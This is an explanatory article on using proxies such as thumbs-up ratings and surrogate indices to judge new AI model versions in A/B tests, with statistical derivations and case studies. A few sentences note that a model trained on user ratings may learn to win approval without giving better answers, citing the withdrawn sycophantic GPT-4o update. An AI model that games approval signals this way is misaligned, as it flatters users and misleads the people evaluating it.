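# Surrogate Endpoints in Adaptive A/B Tests of Deployed AI Models

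## What is an A/B test of model versions, and why use a proxy?

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. Internet companies have used these tests to judge new features for about two decades. Companies that run AI assistants now use them to decide whether to replace a model. Some users get the current version, others get the candidate, and the company launches the candidate if its users do better. Each version, together with the users who get it, is called an arm of the test.

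Deciding which version does better requires a measurement. The company cares about an outcome, written Y, such as whether a user still uses the assistant three months later or whether its advice helped that user. A week-long test can't measure either. The tester therefore measures a proxy, written S, and infers the outcome from it. The proxy, which statisticians call a surrogate, is a cheaper or earlier measurement, such as a thumbs-up rating or a return visit within the week. The accuracy of the inference depends on the relation between S and Y, which a new model version can change.

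### From candidate to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a new version of the model behind ChatGPT reaches the public. OpenAI first runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test problems in mathematics, coding and chat that involve no users. It treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be, so it is already relying on proxies well before the A/B test. Experienced staff also talk to the model to catch problems that automated scores miss, and safety evaluations can block the launch if the model falls below a set bar. If the candidate still looks like an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. People then weigh all of this evidence and decide whether to launch, without using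 a formula.

A live test is useful because offline scores can mislead. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) describes a common case in which an update passes a full set of offline benchmarks and then shows no gain with real users. The paper also notes that some business platforms cannot run live tests, because keeping a control group on the old model costs too much and gives customers inconsistent products. These companies switch everyone at once and try to estimate the effect afterwards from observational data.

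Where a test is possible, assigning users to versions is simple. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a live AI design product that sorts users into 1,000 buckets using a hash of each user's ID (a number that looks random but is the same on every visit). For four days each arm got 1% of users. After that, 100 buckets got the existing system and another 100 got the new one. The slow start limits the damage if a version is broken. Because the hash never changes, each user stays in one arm throughout, which matters for any effect that builds up with exposure. Other conditions can still change during a live test, and this product moved to a newer default model partway through the study.

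Meta's practice looks much the same. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each model update, the team typically gives 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one, and measures the results over one week. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) also reports seven-day results, for a conversational assistant at Meta. Test slots there are limited, and a typical experiment settles only a few of the comparisons teams want to make. Li, Nath and colleagues therefore checked offline scores against past A/B results as a way to choose what to test, but the randomised test remains the evidence for a launch.

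### What the test estimates

Each user *i* has two potential outcomes, $Y_i(1)$ with the new version and $Y_i(0)$ with the current one. The effect of the new version on that user is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, which nobody can observe because each user gets only one version. The statistician Donald Rubin described causal effects in these terms in a 1974 paper, which Vermeer cites in *Design of Experiments*, a tutorial for people who run online tests.

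An experiment can recover the average of these differences over all users, the average treatment effect:

$$\tau = E[Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

Users are assigned to versions at random, so the two arms are alike on average in everything else, and the difference between their mean outcomes is an unbiased estimate of τ. If users chose their own version, enthusiasts would gather in the new model's arm, and the comparison would mix their habits with the model's effect. An unbiased estimate also requires that one user's outcome not depend on which arm other users are in. This assumption is usually reasonable for a private chat, but less so for an assistant that a team shares.

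The same applies to the proxy. Each user has potential values $S_i(1)$ and $S_i(0)$, and the test gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect on S. But randomisation does not justify inferring an effect on Y from an effect on S.

Some metrics that companies use do not measure an average treatment effect, even on the proxy. Nie and colleagues use both engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the week in which a user engaged, averaged over everyone in the arm, so it compares groups that randomization made comparable. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Because the model influences who engages, the users counted in each arm are no longer comparable. Suppose that 50 users in the control arm chat for ten minutes each, and that the new version keeps an equivalent 50 at ten minutes and draws in ten more people for two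 minutes each. Depth falls from 10 minutes to about 8.7, although the new version made nobody chat less.

### How many users it takes

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is really there. The usual target is 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the number of users this requires in a few lines. With *n* users in each arm and an outcome whose variance is σ², the standard error of the difference between the arms is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The tester declares an effect when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, at 2.8 standard errors in all. Solving for *n* gives

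$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

users per arm, which practitioners round up to 16σ²/δ².

Suppose the outcome is retention, and half of all users are still there after three months. A yes-or-no outcome with rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.25. To detect a change of 0.1 percentage points, from 50% to 50.1%, the tester needs 15.68 × 0.25 / 0.001², or about 3.9 million users in each arm. Detecting a change of a full point would take only 39,200 per arm, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the change.

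Whether a change of a tenth of a point is worth detecting depends on the product. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.1% of that is 1.2 million people. A company of that size can find the 7.8 million users needed to test for such a change. If each arm gets 10% of users, as at Meta, the product needs 39 million users to run that test. A product with one million users cannot reliably detect a change below about 0.28 points, even if all of them are in the test.

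Running the test for longer helps less than one would expect. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, averaged the results of 500 experiments at YouTube. For the number of daily active users, 14 days of data gave a confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) only 24% narrower than a single day did. Fresh users every day would have narrowed it by 73%. The reason is that the same people come back and behave much as they did before, so their later days add little information. In Li and Yu's formula the width after *T* days, relative to one day, is

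$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \rho\,\frac{T-1}{T}},$$

where ρ is the correlation between a user's behaviour on different days. A 24% reduction implies a ρ of roughly 0.55, and then no test, however long, narrows the interval by more than about 26%. Three-month retention is worse still in this respect, since each user supplies a single yes or no.

Correlation also causes errors when testers count the wrong unit. If a company randomises users but analyses individual sessions or replies, it has fewer independent observations than rows of data. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, describe an experiment on 10% of daily traffic for which the standard formula gave a duration of one week, but allowing for correlation within users raised it to four weeks.

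A test that is too small misses good versions and also makes the improvements it finds less reliable. Kohavi and colleagues calculate how often a statistically significant improvement is false when only 10% of the changes a company tries really help, a success rate they list for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. The share is 22% at 80% power and 53% at 20% power. At 20% power, the real improvements also look larger than they are.

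### Fixed and adaptive experiments

In a fixed experiment, the tester chooses the number of users, the split between arms and the end date in advance, and analyses the data once. In an adaptive experiment, the tester changes the assignment probabilities or stops arms in response to incoming data. This is useful when a team has six checkpoints of a model but can run only one test, because it can move users away from the weak checkpoints while the test is still running.

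Someone who checks the results every day and stops the first time the difference passes 1.96 standard errors will announce false improvements far more often than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance for random variation to produce a difference that large. Designs that plan for several looks therefore set a stricter threshold at some or all of them. Group sequential tests, which analyse the data at a series of planned points, typically need a maximum sample 20–30% larger than a fixed test does, according to the glossary of Spotify's experimentation platform. For the retention example, that means up to about 5 million users per arm, though a test that stops early uses fewer.

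An adaptive test also needs results while users are still entering it. If enrolment takes a week and the outcome takes three months, the last user is assigned to an arm long before the first outcome arrives, so the test can adapt only to a proxy that is available during enrolment.

### Late, costly or unobservable

The most familiar reason for using a proxy is that the outcome of interest takes too long to measure. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) lists monthly return visits as something the company watches and long-term subscription as something it hopes for. A seven-day test can't measure either. Waiting is hardly practical, because models change too fast. Nie and colleagues deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month, so by the time three-month retention was known, Meta would already have replaced the model two or three times. A company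 that keeps its records can still check later whether first-week visits predicted the long-term outcomes.

Other outcomes can be measured immediately but are expensive. A doctor can read a conversation and judge whether an assistant explained a set of lab results correctly, but no company will pay doctors to read every medical chat in a test with millions of users. OpenAI worked with over 90 physicians in more than 30 countries only to write the rubrics for evaluating such conversations. A user's thumbs-up is free, and a second language model acting as judge is cheap. The design-product study used such a judge to flag follow-up messages in which users asked for a correction, but did not validate its labels against human ones. When an outcome is expensive rather than slow, the tester can pay to measure it on a small random sample of users, called the labelled sample, and use the results to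 check or correct the cheap measurement.

The hardest case is an outcome that no one can observe directly, such as whether the user was better off. OpenAI writes that it cares more about whether people leave "having done what you came for" than about time spent or clicks. But when someone asks for help with a difficult conversation with their boss, the company sees only the chat, not the conversation with the boss. If the user does not come back, the advice may have worked or the user may have given up on it. OpenAI also says that less time in the product is often a sign of success, so it is unclear whether usage should go up or down. A follow-up survey or an expert's opinion would help, but these are also proxies, though perhaps better ones.

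A team can easily mistake one of these situations for another. It may adopt weekly return visits as a proxy because three-month retention takes too long to measure, and validate them carefully against retention. But if the team's goal is to benefit users, retention is itself a proxy, and the team still needs to check how well retention tracks that benefit.

Companies developed most of this practice on features that engineers designed by hand, but they can train a language model on the same kind of signal that the A/B test later uses as a proxy. Nie and colleagues used models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to select some of their training examples. OpenAI added users' thumbs ratings to the training rewards for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days. If a version trained this way gets more thumbs-ups than its predecessor,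 its answers may have improved, or it may have learned to win approval without giving better answers.

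## When does an effect on the proxy equal an effect on the outcome?

Medical researchers faced this problem long before internet companies did. A cancer trial that measures survival takes years, so researchers often check whether tumours have shrunk instead. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, counts a measurement as a surrogate only if a test for a difference between the treatments on that measurement is also a valid test for a difference in the true outcome.

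To make this definition usable, Prentice required that, among patients with the same proxy, the treatment tells nothing more about the outcome. Write W = 1 for a user who gets the new model version and W = 0 for a user who gets the current one. For a proxy measured once, the condition is

$$\Pr(Y \mid S, W) = \Pr(Y \mid S).$$

The proxy must also predict the outcome. Otherwise a treatment could change the proxy by any amount without changing the outcome.

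For thumbs-up ratings, the condition is that users who give a thumbs-up must be equally likely to benefit whichever version they used, and so must users who don't. Prentice describes how tumour shrinkage can fail this condition, because a treatment may shrink tumours well but be toxic enough to kill patients in another way. Thumbs-up ratings would fail similarly if a new model version's answers pleased users as much as before but contained more errors that they didn't notice.

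Under Prentice's definition, whether a measurement is a surrogate depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, thumbs-ups might work for comparing a faster version of a model with a slower one, but not for comparing two versions with different personalities. The definition also concerns only whether there is an effect, while a company deciding whether to pay for a more expensive model needs to know how large the effect is.

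### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, turned Prentice's condition into a way of estimating the size of the effect. Their method needs two datasets. The experiment supplies each user's version, background traits X and proxies S, but not the outcome, which hasn't happened yet. The second dataset covers other people, for whom the company knows X, S and Y. It doesn't have to record which treatment they received. The calculation then goes as follows:

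1. On the second dataset, learn to predict Y from S and X. The prediction m(s, x) is the average outcome among people with proxies s and traits x, which is the link between proxy and outcome.
2. Apply this prediction to every user in the experiment.
3. Average the predictions in each arm and take the difference.

With n₁ users in the new version's arm and n₀ in the other, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,W_i=1} \hat m(S_i, X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,W_i=0} \hat m(S_i, X_i).$$

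The predicted outcome is called the surrogate index. It can combine several proxies, weighting them by how well they predict the outcome, so nobody has to decide by hand how many return visits a thumbs-up is worth.

Suppose that 50% of the old version's users give a thumbs-up, and 60% of them benefit later. Among the rest, who give a thumbs-down or no rating, 40% benefit. Overall, 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50% of users benefit. In the A/B test, 60% of the new version's users give a thumbs-up. Assuming the link between ratings and benefit is unchanged, the index predicts that 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52% of them will benefit. The predicted gain is only 2 points, despite a 10-point rise in thumbs-ups, because users who give a thumbs-up are only 20 points more likely to benefit than the others.

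Testing for an effect on the index also takes far fewer users than testing for one on the outcome. Benefit is a yes-or-no outcome with a variance of 0.25, so detecting a gain of 2 points with the usual 80% power takes about 9,800 users per arm. The index takes only two values, 0.6 and 0.4, and its variance is 0.01, so 392 users per arm are enough if the company knows the link exactly.

This saving arises because the index replaces each user's outcome with an average, which removes all the variation that the thumbs-up can't predict, here 96% of the total. Oddly, a proxy that predicts the outcome poorly therefore gives a narrower confidence interval. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) warns about this, drawing on the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The interval accounts for random variation but not for errors in the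 assumptions behind the index.

### The three assumptions

Athey and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, the average effect on the index equals the average effect on the outcome. Here D = E denotes the experiment, D = O denotes the second dataset, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

Random assignment means that, among users with the same traits, the version a user gets has nothing to do with how that user would respond to either version:

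$$W \perp \big(Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)\big) \mid X,\, D = E.$$

A company that sorts users into arms by a hash of their IDs satisfies this by design.

The surrogacy assumption is Prentice's condition with background traits added:

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X,\, D = E.$$

The effect on later benefit can be inferred from the effect on the proxies only if two users in the test with the same traits and the same proxies have the same chance of benefiting, whichever version they used. This condition fails if the new version has effects on later benefit that the proxies don't capture. According to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), such effects are common in practice.

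A model launch strains this assumption in another way because a launched model, unlike a training course, continues indefinitely. A user's benefit over three months depends partly on answers the model gives after a week-long test ends. For the assumption to hold, the first week's ratings would have to capture the effect of those later answers too. Sigerson and colleagues list this among the field's open problems and say that a permanent change to a service violates the classical surrogacy assumption by definition. Their workshop dealt mainly with ranking algorithms, though they note that chatbots may pose a similar problem.

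The comparability assumption connects the two datasets:

$$D \perp Y \mid S, X.$$

People with the same proxies and traits must have the same distribution of outcomes in the experiment and the second dataset. This can fail if the users have changed. For example, the early users of an assistant may have been programmers who gave a thumbs-up when the code ran, while the later ones are students who give one when an essay sounds good. Every combination of proxies and traits in the experiment must also be possible in the second dataset. If the new version leads people to use the assistant in ways that no older version did, the company has no past outcomes to use in predicting theirs.

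A short derivation shows where each assumption enters. Within the experiment, the average outcome under the new version is

$$E[Y(1)] = E[Y \mid W=1] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid S, X, W=1] \,\big|\, W=1\big] = E[m(S,X) \mid W=1].$$

Random assignment justifies the first step. The middle step holds for any data, since it only averages within groups of similar users and then across the groups. The last step replaces the new arm's link between proxy and outcome, which nobody has observed, with the link from the second dataset. This requires both surrogacy and comparability.

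*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) treats both assumptions as claims that the link between proxy and outcome stays the same, across arms for surrogacy and across datasets for comparability. When the second dataset comes from users of older versions, the two assumptions together require the new version's link to equal the older versions' link. The company can't check this with the data it has, because the experiment contains no outcomes and the second dataset contains no users of the new version. Athey and colleagues prove that in this situation nothing in the two datasets could contradict the three assumptions.

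### Why a correlation among users is not enough

A company that uses thumbs-ups as a proxy needs to know whether a version that raises thumbs-ups also raises benefit. It can't establish this just by showing that users who give a thumbs-up benefit more often than those who don't, because that compares different users of the same version.

The numbers in the example above can also arise when the rating has no bearing on benefit. Suppose that half of the users bring well-defined tasks to the assistant and half bring vague ones. With well-defined tasks, 75% of users give a thumbs-up and 70% benefit. With vague tasks, 25% give a thumbs-up and 30% benefit. Within each group, the users who give a thumbs-up are no more likely to benefit than the others. Across all users, though, the share who benefit is 60% among those who give a thumbs-up and 40% among the rest.

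Now a friendlier version raises the thumbs-up share by ten points in each group and changes nothing else. The overall share goes from 50% to 60%, and the index again predicts a gain of 2 points, but the true gain is zero.

Surrogacy fails here even though the new version has no effect on benefit that bypasses the rating. The friendlier tone raises the share of thumbs-ups that come from people with vague tasks, so in the new arm only 58.3% of the users who give a thumbs-up go on to benefit, instead of 60%. Recording the type of task and including it in X removes the error, because the rating doesn't predict benefit among users with the same type of task, but the company has to know to record that trait.

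Traits like this are common on real platforms but hard to measure. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of free time, since people who have more of it use a product more this week and are also more likely to be using it months later. They also cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which methods that relied on observational data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its sign wrong.

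*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) shows that an unmeasured trait that affects both proxy and outcome violates comparability as well as surrogacy. Hung and Chen correct for the trait with indirect measurements of it, such as test scores that partly reflect ability. On data from the Job Corps training programme, their estimates came close to the experimental result in cases where the standard index was biased. Their correction still assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy. Because treatment and outcome never appear in the same dataset, no adjustment can recover a direct effect.

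Even if a proxy predicts the outcome perfectly within each arm, the arm with the better proxy can have the worse outcome. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows how this can happen when each arm's users lie on a straight line relating proxy to outcome, but the line differs between arms. The paper's medical example is hormone replacement therapy, which lowers cholesterol. People with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, but a randomised trial found that the therapy increased cardiac events. In cancer research, according to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, candidate surrogates usually predict individual patients' outcomes but less often predict the effects of treatments on those outcomes.

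### How large the error can be

Athey and colleagues also derive the error that results when an assumption fails. Leaving out background traits, let m₁(s) and m₀(s) be the links in the new and current arms. Let ρ be the share of all users in the test who are in the new arm, and ρ(s) the share among users with proxy value s. If surrogacy fails and comparability holds, the true effect minus the index's estimate is

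$$E\left[\big(m_1(S) - m_0(S)\big)\cdot\frac{\rho(S)\,(1-\rho(S))}{\rho\,(1-\rho)}\right].$$

The difference in parentheses is the effect that bypasses the proxy. The fraction is small when the version a user had can be predicted almost perfectly from the proxy. In the thumbs-up example, the rating is a poor predictor. With arms of equal size, the new version accounts for 55% of the users who gave a thumbs-up and 44% of the others, and the fraction averages 0.99, so nearly all of the bypassing effect becomes error. If the company is confident only that the two versions differ in benefit by at most two points among users with the same rating, the predicted gain is two points but the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to about four.

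If comparability fails and surrogacy holds, the error is

$$E\left[\big(m_E(S) - m_O(S)\big)\cdot\frac{\rho(S)-\rho}{\rho\,(1-\rho)}\right],$$

where the subscripts stand for the experiment and the second dataset. This is small when the new version barely changes the proxy, because the index then predicts almost no effect in the first place. The fraction also averages to zero across users. So if the people in the second dataset were, say, five points more likely to benefit at every rating, the estimate would still be right, because the five points cancel when the tester subtracts one arm from the other.

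The error does not cancel if the gap in benefit rates between people who gave a thumbs-up and the rest has changed since the older data were collected. For example, if 70% of the people who gave a thumbs-up in the older data benefited and 40% of the rest did, the index would predict a gain of 3 points when the true gain is 2. When both assumptions fail, the two errors add, and may or may not partly offset each other. The index still correctly estimates the new version's effect on a weighted combination of short-term measurements, but this is not the effect on the outcome.

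Athey and colleagues recommend using several proxies, since an effect that bypasses one may show up in another. In their example, a company learns from informative advertisements that people who click tend to buy, then tests a clickbait advertisement that raises clicks but not purchases. An index that combines clicks with time spent on the website would probably estimate the effect on purchases more accurately, because people who arrive by clickbait tend to leave quickly. A company testing an AI assistant might similarly combine ratings with return visits and requests for corrections. Extra proxies help only if they capture what the ratings miss, so more measures of how pleasant an answer was would not reveal an error in it.

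### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tried the index on an experiment whose long-term result they already knew. In the late 1980s, researchers in California ran a randomised trial of Greater Avenues for Independence, a programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, they assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Employment records cover the next 36 quarters, and over those nine years the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

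Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term outcomes to see whether they could have found this sooner. Their second dataset had 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, where the same programme had run, and they ignored who had taken part in it. They used employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters as proxies.

The index estimated an effect of 1.1 points using proxy data from one quarter, and 6.1 points using data from six quarters. The six-quarter estimate was close to the true effect of 6.4 points and was available seven and a half years sooner. Its standard errors were 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of outcomes. Assuming that the average effect of the first six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, nearly twice the true effect, because the programme's effect faded.

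This is a good result, but the problem was easier than predicting the effect of a new model version. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 30% of the total effect (11.7 × 6/36 is just under 2 of the 6.4 points). Athey and colleagues also knew the nine-year effect, so they could see that six quarters were enough and one was not. Finally, the second dataset included people who had gone through the same programme, whereas data on older model versions include nobody who has used the new one. The programme did vary by site, with Riverside pushing participants to take any job and the other sites putting more weight on training.

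The complete records also let Athey and colleagues test the assumptions directly. When they used proxies from only one quarter, people in the programme still had an employment rate 5.2 percentage points higher than control-group members with the same proxies and traits, so surrogacy clearly failed. When they used proxies from six quarters, the remaining difference was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

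Comparability failed even with six quarters of data. Employment in Riverside was 1.1 points lower than among people elsewhere with the same proxies and traits. The index still did well. A likely reason is that this test checks for a uniform difference between the datasets, which cancels out when the arms are compared.

The result still depends heavily on the assumptions. When Athey and colleagues dropped surrogacy, six quarters of data were compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. When they dropped comparability instead, the range was −7.6 to +19.4 points. They therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that researchers can rely on a track record as well as an argument. Netflix has similarly compared short-term with long-term results across 200 of its own A/B tests. Researchers have also used the method to study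 free college tuition and changes to Twitter (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2022, *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*).

### Simulated users

Some companies hope to test even faster by replacing users with a language model. The model takes on a user's profile, sees one of the two versions, and produces the click or rating that such a user might have given. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), by researchers at Spotify, treats this simulated response as a proxy for the real one. If surrogacy and comparability hold between the simulated response and the real one, the company can use data from an experiment on humans to correct the simulated responses, even if the simulated users don't behave like real people.

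Persson and colleagues tried this on 417 old headline tests from the website Upworthy in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Readers clicked on the questions less often, by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, predicted click rates for the same headlines, and its predictions showed only 39% of that effect. Correcting the predictions with a flexible model fitted to real clicks raised the share to 68%. Persson and colleagues describe this as closing the gap because the remaining difference is within sampling error. But with 417 tests, the sampling error is large, so a sizeable gap may remain.

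Clicks were the outcome in that study. If the company cares about something later, surrogacy has to hold twice in succession. Let S* be the simulated rating, S the rating a real user would give, and Y the user's later benefit. The company then needs both

$$S \perp W \mid S^*, X \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y \perp W \mid S, X,$$

as well as comparability at each step. The errors compound. Suppose that simulated users, without any correction, showed 39% of the true effect on thumbs-ups. The company would see a rise of 3.9 points instead of 10, and the index would turn this into a predicted gain of 0.8 points instead of 2. Better simulation would fix only that part of the error. For the friendlier version that helped nobody, a perfect simulation of the ratings would still predict a gain of 2 points.

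Past experiments with real users can show that a simulation is inaccurate, but not that an accurate one will remain so for a new kind of treatment. Persson and colleagues conclude that a test on simulated users is "correct only by assumption", whereas a test on people is correct by design. They find the assumptions hardest to justify for truly novel treatments, where simulation would save the most. They recommend a pilot on real users for these treatments, with a larger pilot when the treatment is more novel or a wrong launch would do more damage.

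## How well have proxies predicted outcomes in past A/B tests?

A company can check whether a proxy leads to the right decision only after the outcome arrives, so it has to use old tests that ran long enough. An analyst makes a decision using only the early data from such a test, then compares it with the decision that the outcome supports.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, tested how well a surrogate index predicted outcomes for 1,098 arms from 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The outcome was the average of a daily measurement over the 63 days after a user entered the test, and the proxies were the first 14 daily values. The index was a linear regression that predicted each user's 63-day average from those 14 values. Zhang and colleagues fitted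 the regression either on the same users' behaviour before the test or on another test in the same part of the product, and the two versions gave closely matching results.

If Netflix launched every arm with a significantly positive effect, decisions based on 14 days of data would agree with decisions based on 63 days about 95% of the time. Of the arms that the index would have launched, 79% also had a significantly positive effect at 63 days, and none had a significantly negative one. The index would have launched only 65% of all the arms with a significantly positive effect at 63 days.

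The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because most arms had no detectable effect. The three percentages together imply that only about 10% of arms were significantly positive at 63 days, so a rule of never launching anything would have been right about 90% of the time. In round numbers, about 105 of the 1,098 arms deserved a launch. The index would have launched 68 of them, missed 37, and launched 18 others. (Zhang and colleagues describe the 95% as agreement on statistical conclusions in general. But 79% of the 63-day results were non-significant, against 86.5% of the index's, so agreement on whether an effect was positive, negative or neither could not have exceeded 92.5%. The figure fits launch decisions better.)

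This was also a fairly easy prediction problem, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average and both estimates came from the same users. If one arm happened to get more enthusiastic members, its early and late results both went up, and this counted as agreement even if the new algorithm had no effect. The index's errors averaged about zero across tests, but large misses were more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

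Two-week tests can be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the improvements. If each one yields 65% as much as a two-month test, Netflix needs about 53% more tests to gain as much in total, and shorter tests could make room for up to four times as many. Zhang and colleagues assume that extra tests cost little, that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones, and that the gains add up. A company with many small algorithm changes to test may meet these assumptions, but one with a new model every month or so will find it harder to fill the extra slots.

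### When early and late effects disagree

Netflix's result is consistent with the views of the experts in the industry review by Sigerson and colleagues. They largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and that the outcome itself, measured early, is often hard to beat as a proxy. Microsoft, for example, found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

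The exceptions they named were changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive monetisation in games, and pricing. Facebook, for example, switched off several quality terms in its ranking, including the ones that demoted clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the reverse when it lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. In both cases, a team that judged the change by a week of activity would probably have made the wrong decision.

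The exceptions may matter more than the general pattern for a company that runs an AI assistant, because a new model version usually changes the quality of the answers. Sigerson and colleagues also say that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time. Reversals are probably over-represented in what companies publish, because they make better stories. But few companies run long tests, so some reversals will also have gone unnoticed.

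### Cash grants and newspaper discounts

The index has a more mixed record outside the technology industry. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested it on nine randomised trials in development economics. The trials covered programmes such as cash transfers, deworming and psychotherapy, and followed people for 5 to 20 years. For each trial, Bernard and colleagues removed the final outcomes, predicted them from earlier survey rounds, and compared the resulting estimate with the real effect.

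The index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. This happened with every prediction method the researchers tried, from a regression on a single proxy to machine learning. They suggest that the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped people, and that the prediction models were biased. Using a method they designed to check this, they found no sign that the bias depended on how well the proxies predicted the outcome. A company therefore can't assume that a better prediction model will remove the bias.

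The same method gave standard errors averaging 52% of those from the real outcomes, which is the precision of a sample nearly four times the size. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound. That seems fair for programmes like these nine, but a new chatbot version could easily have a harmful effect that its proxies miss, which would make the index too high.

An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used the index to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. The newspaper only needs to know whether the discount would raise or lower long-term revenue from each subscriber, so errors in the size of the effect matter only if they change its sign.

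Yang and colleagues' first experiment covered about 45,000 subscribers, of whom 806 paid $4.99 a week instead of $6.93 for eight weeks. The proxies were revenue and reading in the website's 20 most visited sections, both measured over six months. After 18 months, they trained one targeting policy on the index and another on the real 18-month revenue, and evaluated both on the real revenue. The policy trained on the index earned $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more.

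Yang and colleagues conclude that the two policies performed about equally well and that large losses can be ruled out. The interval is wide, though. For scale, the index projected that targeting would gain $40 per subscriber over three years. The two policies also agreed on 72% of subscribers, which may not be much better than chance. Two random policies that each gave the discount to about a fifth of subscribers, as the policy for three-year revenue did, would agree on about 68%. The $4–5 million that they report as the total gain from two experiments is the index's own three-year projection.

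The length of the proxy window mattered a lot. An index built on only the first month of data produced a policy no better than offering no discounts, probably because the discount lasted eight weeks and the data couldn't include reactions to the price going back up. A launched model version has no equivalent end date to wait for.

### Separating true effects from shared noise

The checks so far tested whether an index learned from individual users correctly estimates a treatment's effect on the outcome. A company with many past experiments can instead learn from the treatments directly. It plots each experiment as a point, with the effect on the proxy on one axis and the effect on the outcome on the other, and looks at whether changes that raised the proxy also raised the outcome. This approach treats the past experiments and the next one as random draws from the same population of possible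 changes.

The plot can mislead, because each point is an estimate. Write $\tau_S$ and $\tau_Y$ for a change's true effects on proxy and outcome, and $e_S$ and $e_Y$ for the errors that come from having a limited number of users. Across experiments, the covariance of the estimated effects is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\tau_S, \hat\tau_Y) = \operatorname{Cov}(\tau_S, \tau_Y) + \operatorname{Cov}(e_S, e_Y).$$

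The company wants to estimate the first term on the right. The second term arises because both estimates come from the same people. If active users click more and buy more, an arm that gets too many of them by chance will appear to raise both clicks and purchases.

Suppose that past changes that raised clicks tended to lower purchases, with a covariance of −1 between the true effects. If the errors have a covariance of +2, the estimated effects have a covariance of +1, and clicks wrongly look like a good proxy for purchases. With four times as many users in every experiment, the error covariance falls to 0.5 and the total becomes −0.5, which at least has the right sign. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating the problem by randomly reshuffling which users belong to which arm. This removes all true effects, but a plot of the estimated effects can still show a strong relationship.

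One remedy is to estimate the error covariance from data on individual users and subtract it. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that with enough experiments, a company can reliably estimate the covariance of the true effects even if the signal in each experiment is weak. Another is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves and estimate the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the errors are independent.

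Subtracting the error covariance is the right way to estimate a proxy's true covariance with the outcome, but it can make the best proxy harder to identify. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the online retailer Zalando. Suppose proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the outcome and an error covariance of 1.0, while proxy B has 0.8 and 0.4. A leads by 2.0 to 1.2 before the correction, but by only 1.0 to 0.8 after a perfect correction. The correction shrinks the gap to a quarter of its former size without reducing the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of experiments, so the company needs sixteen times as many experiments to rank A and B equally reliably.

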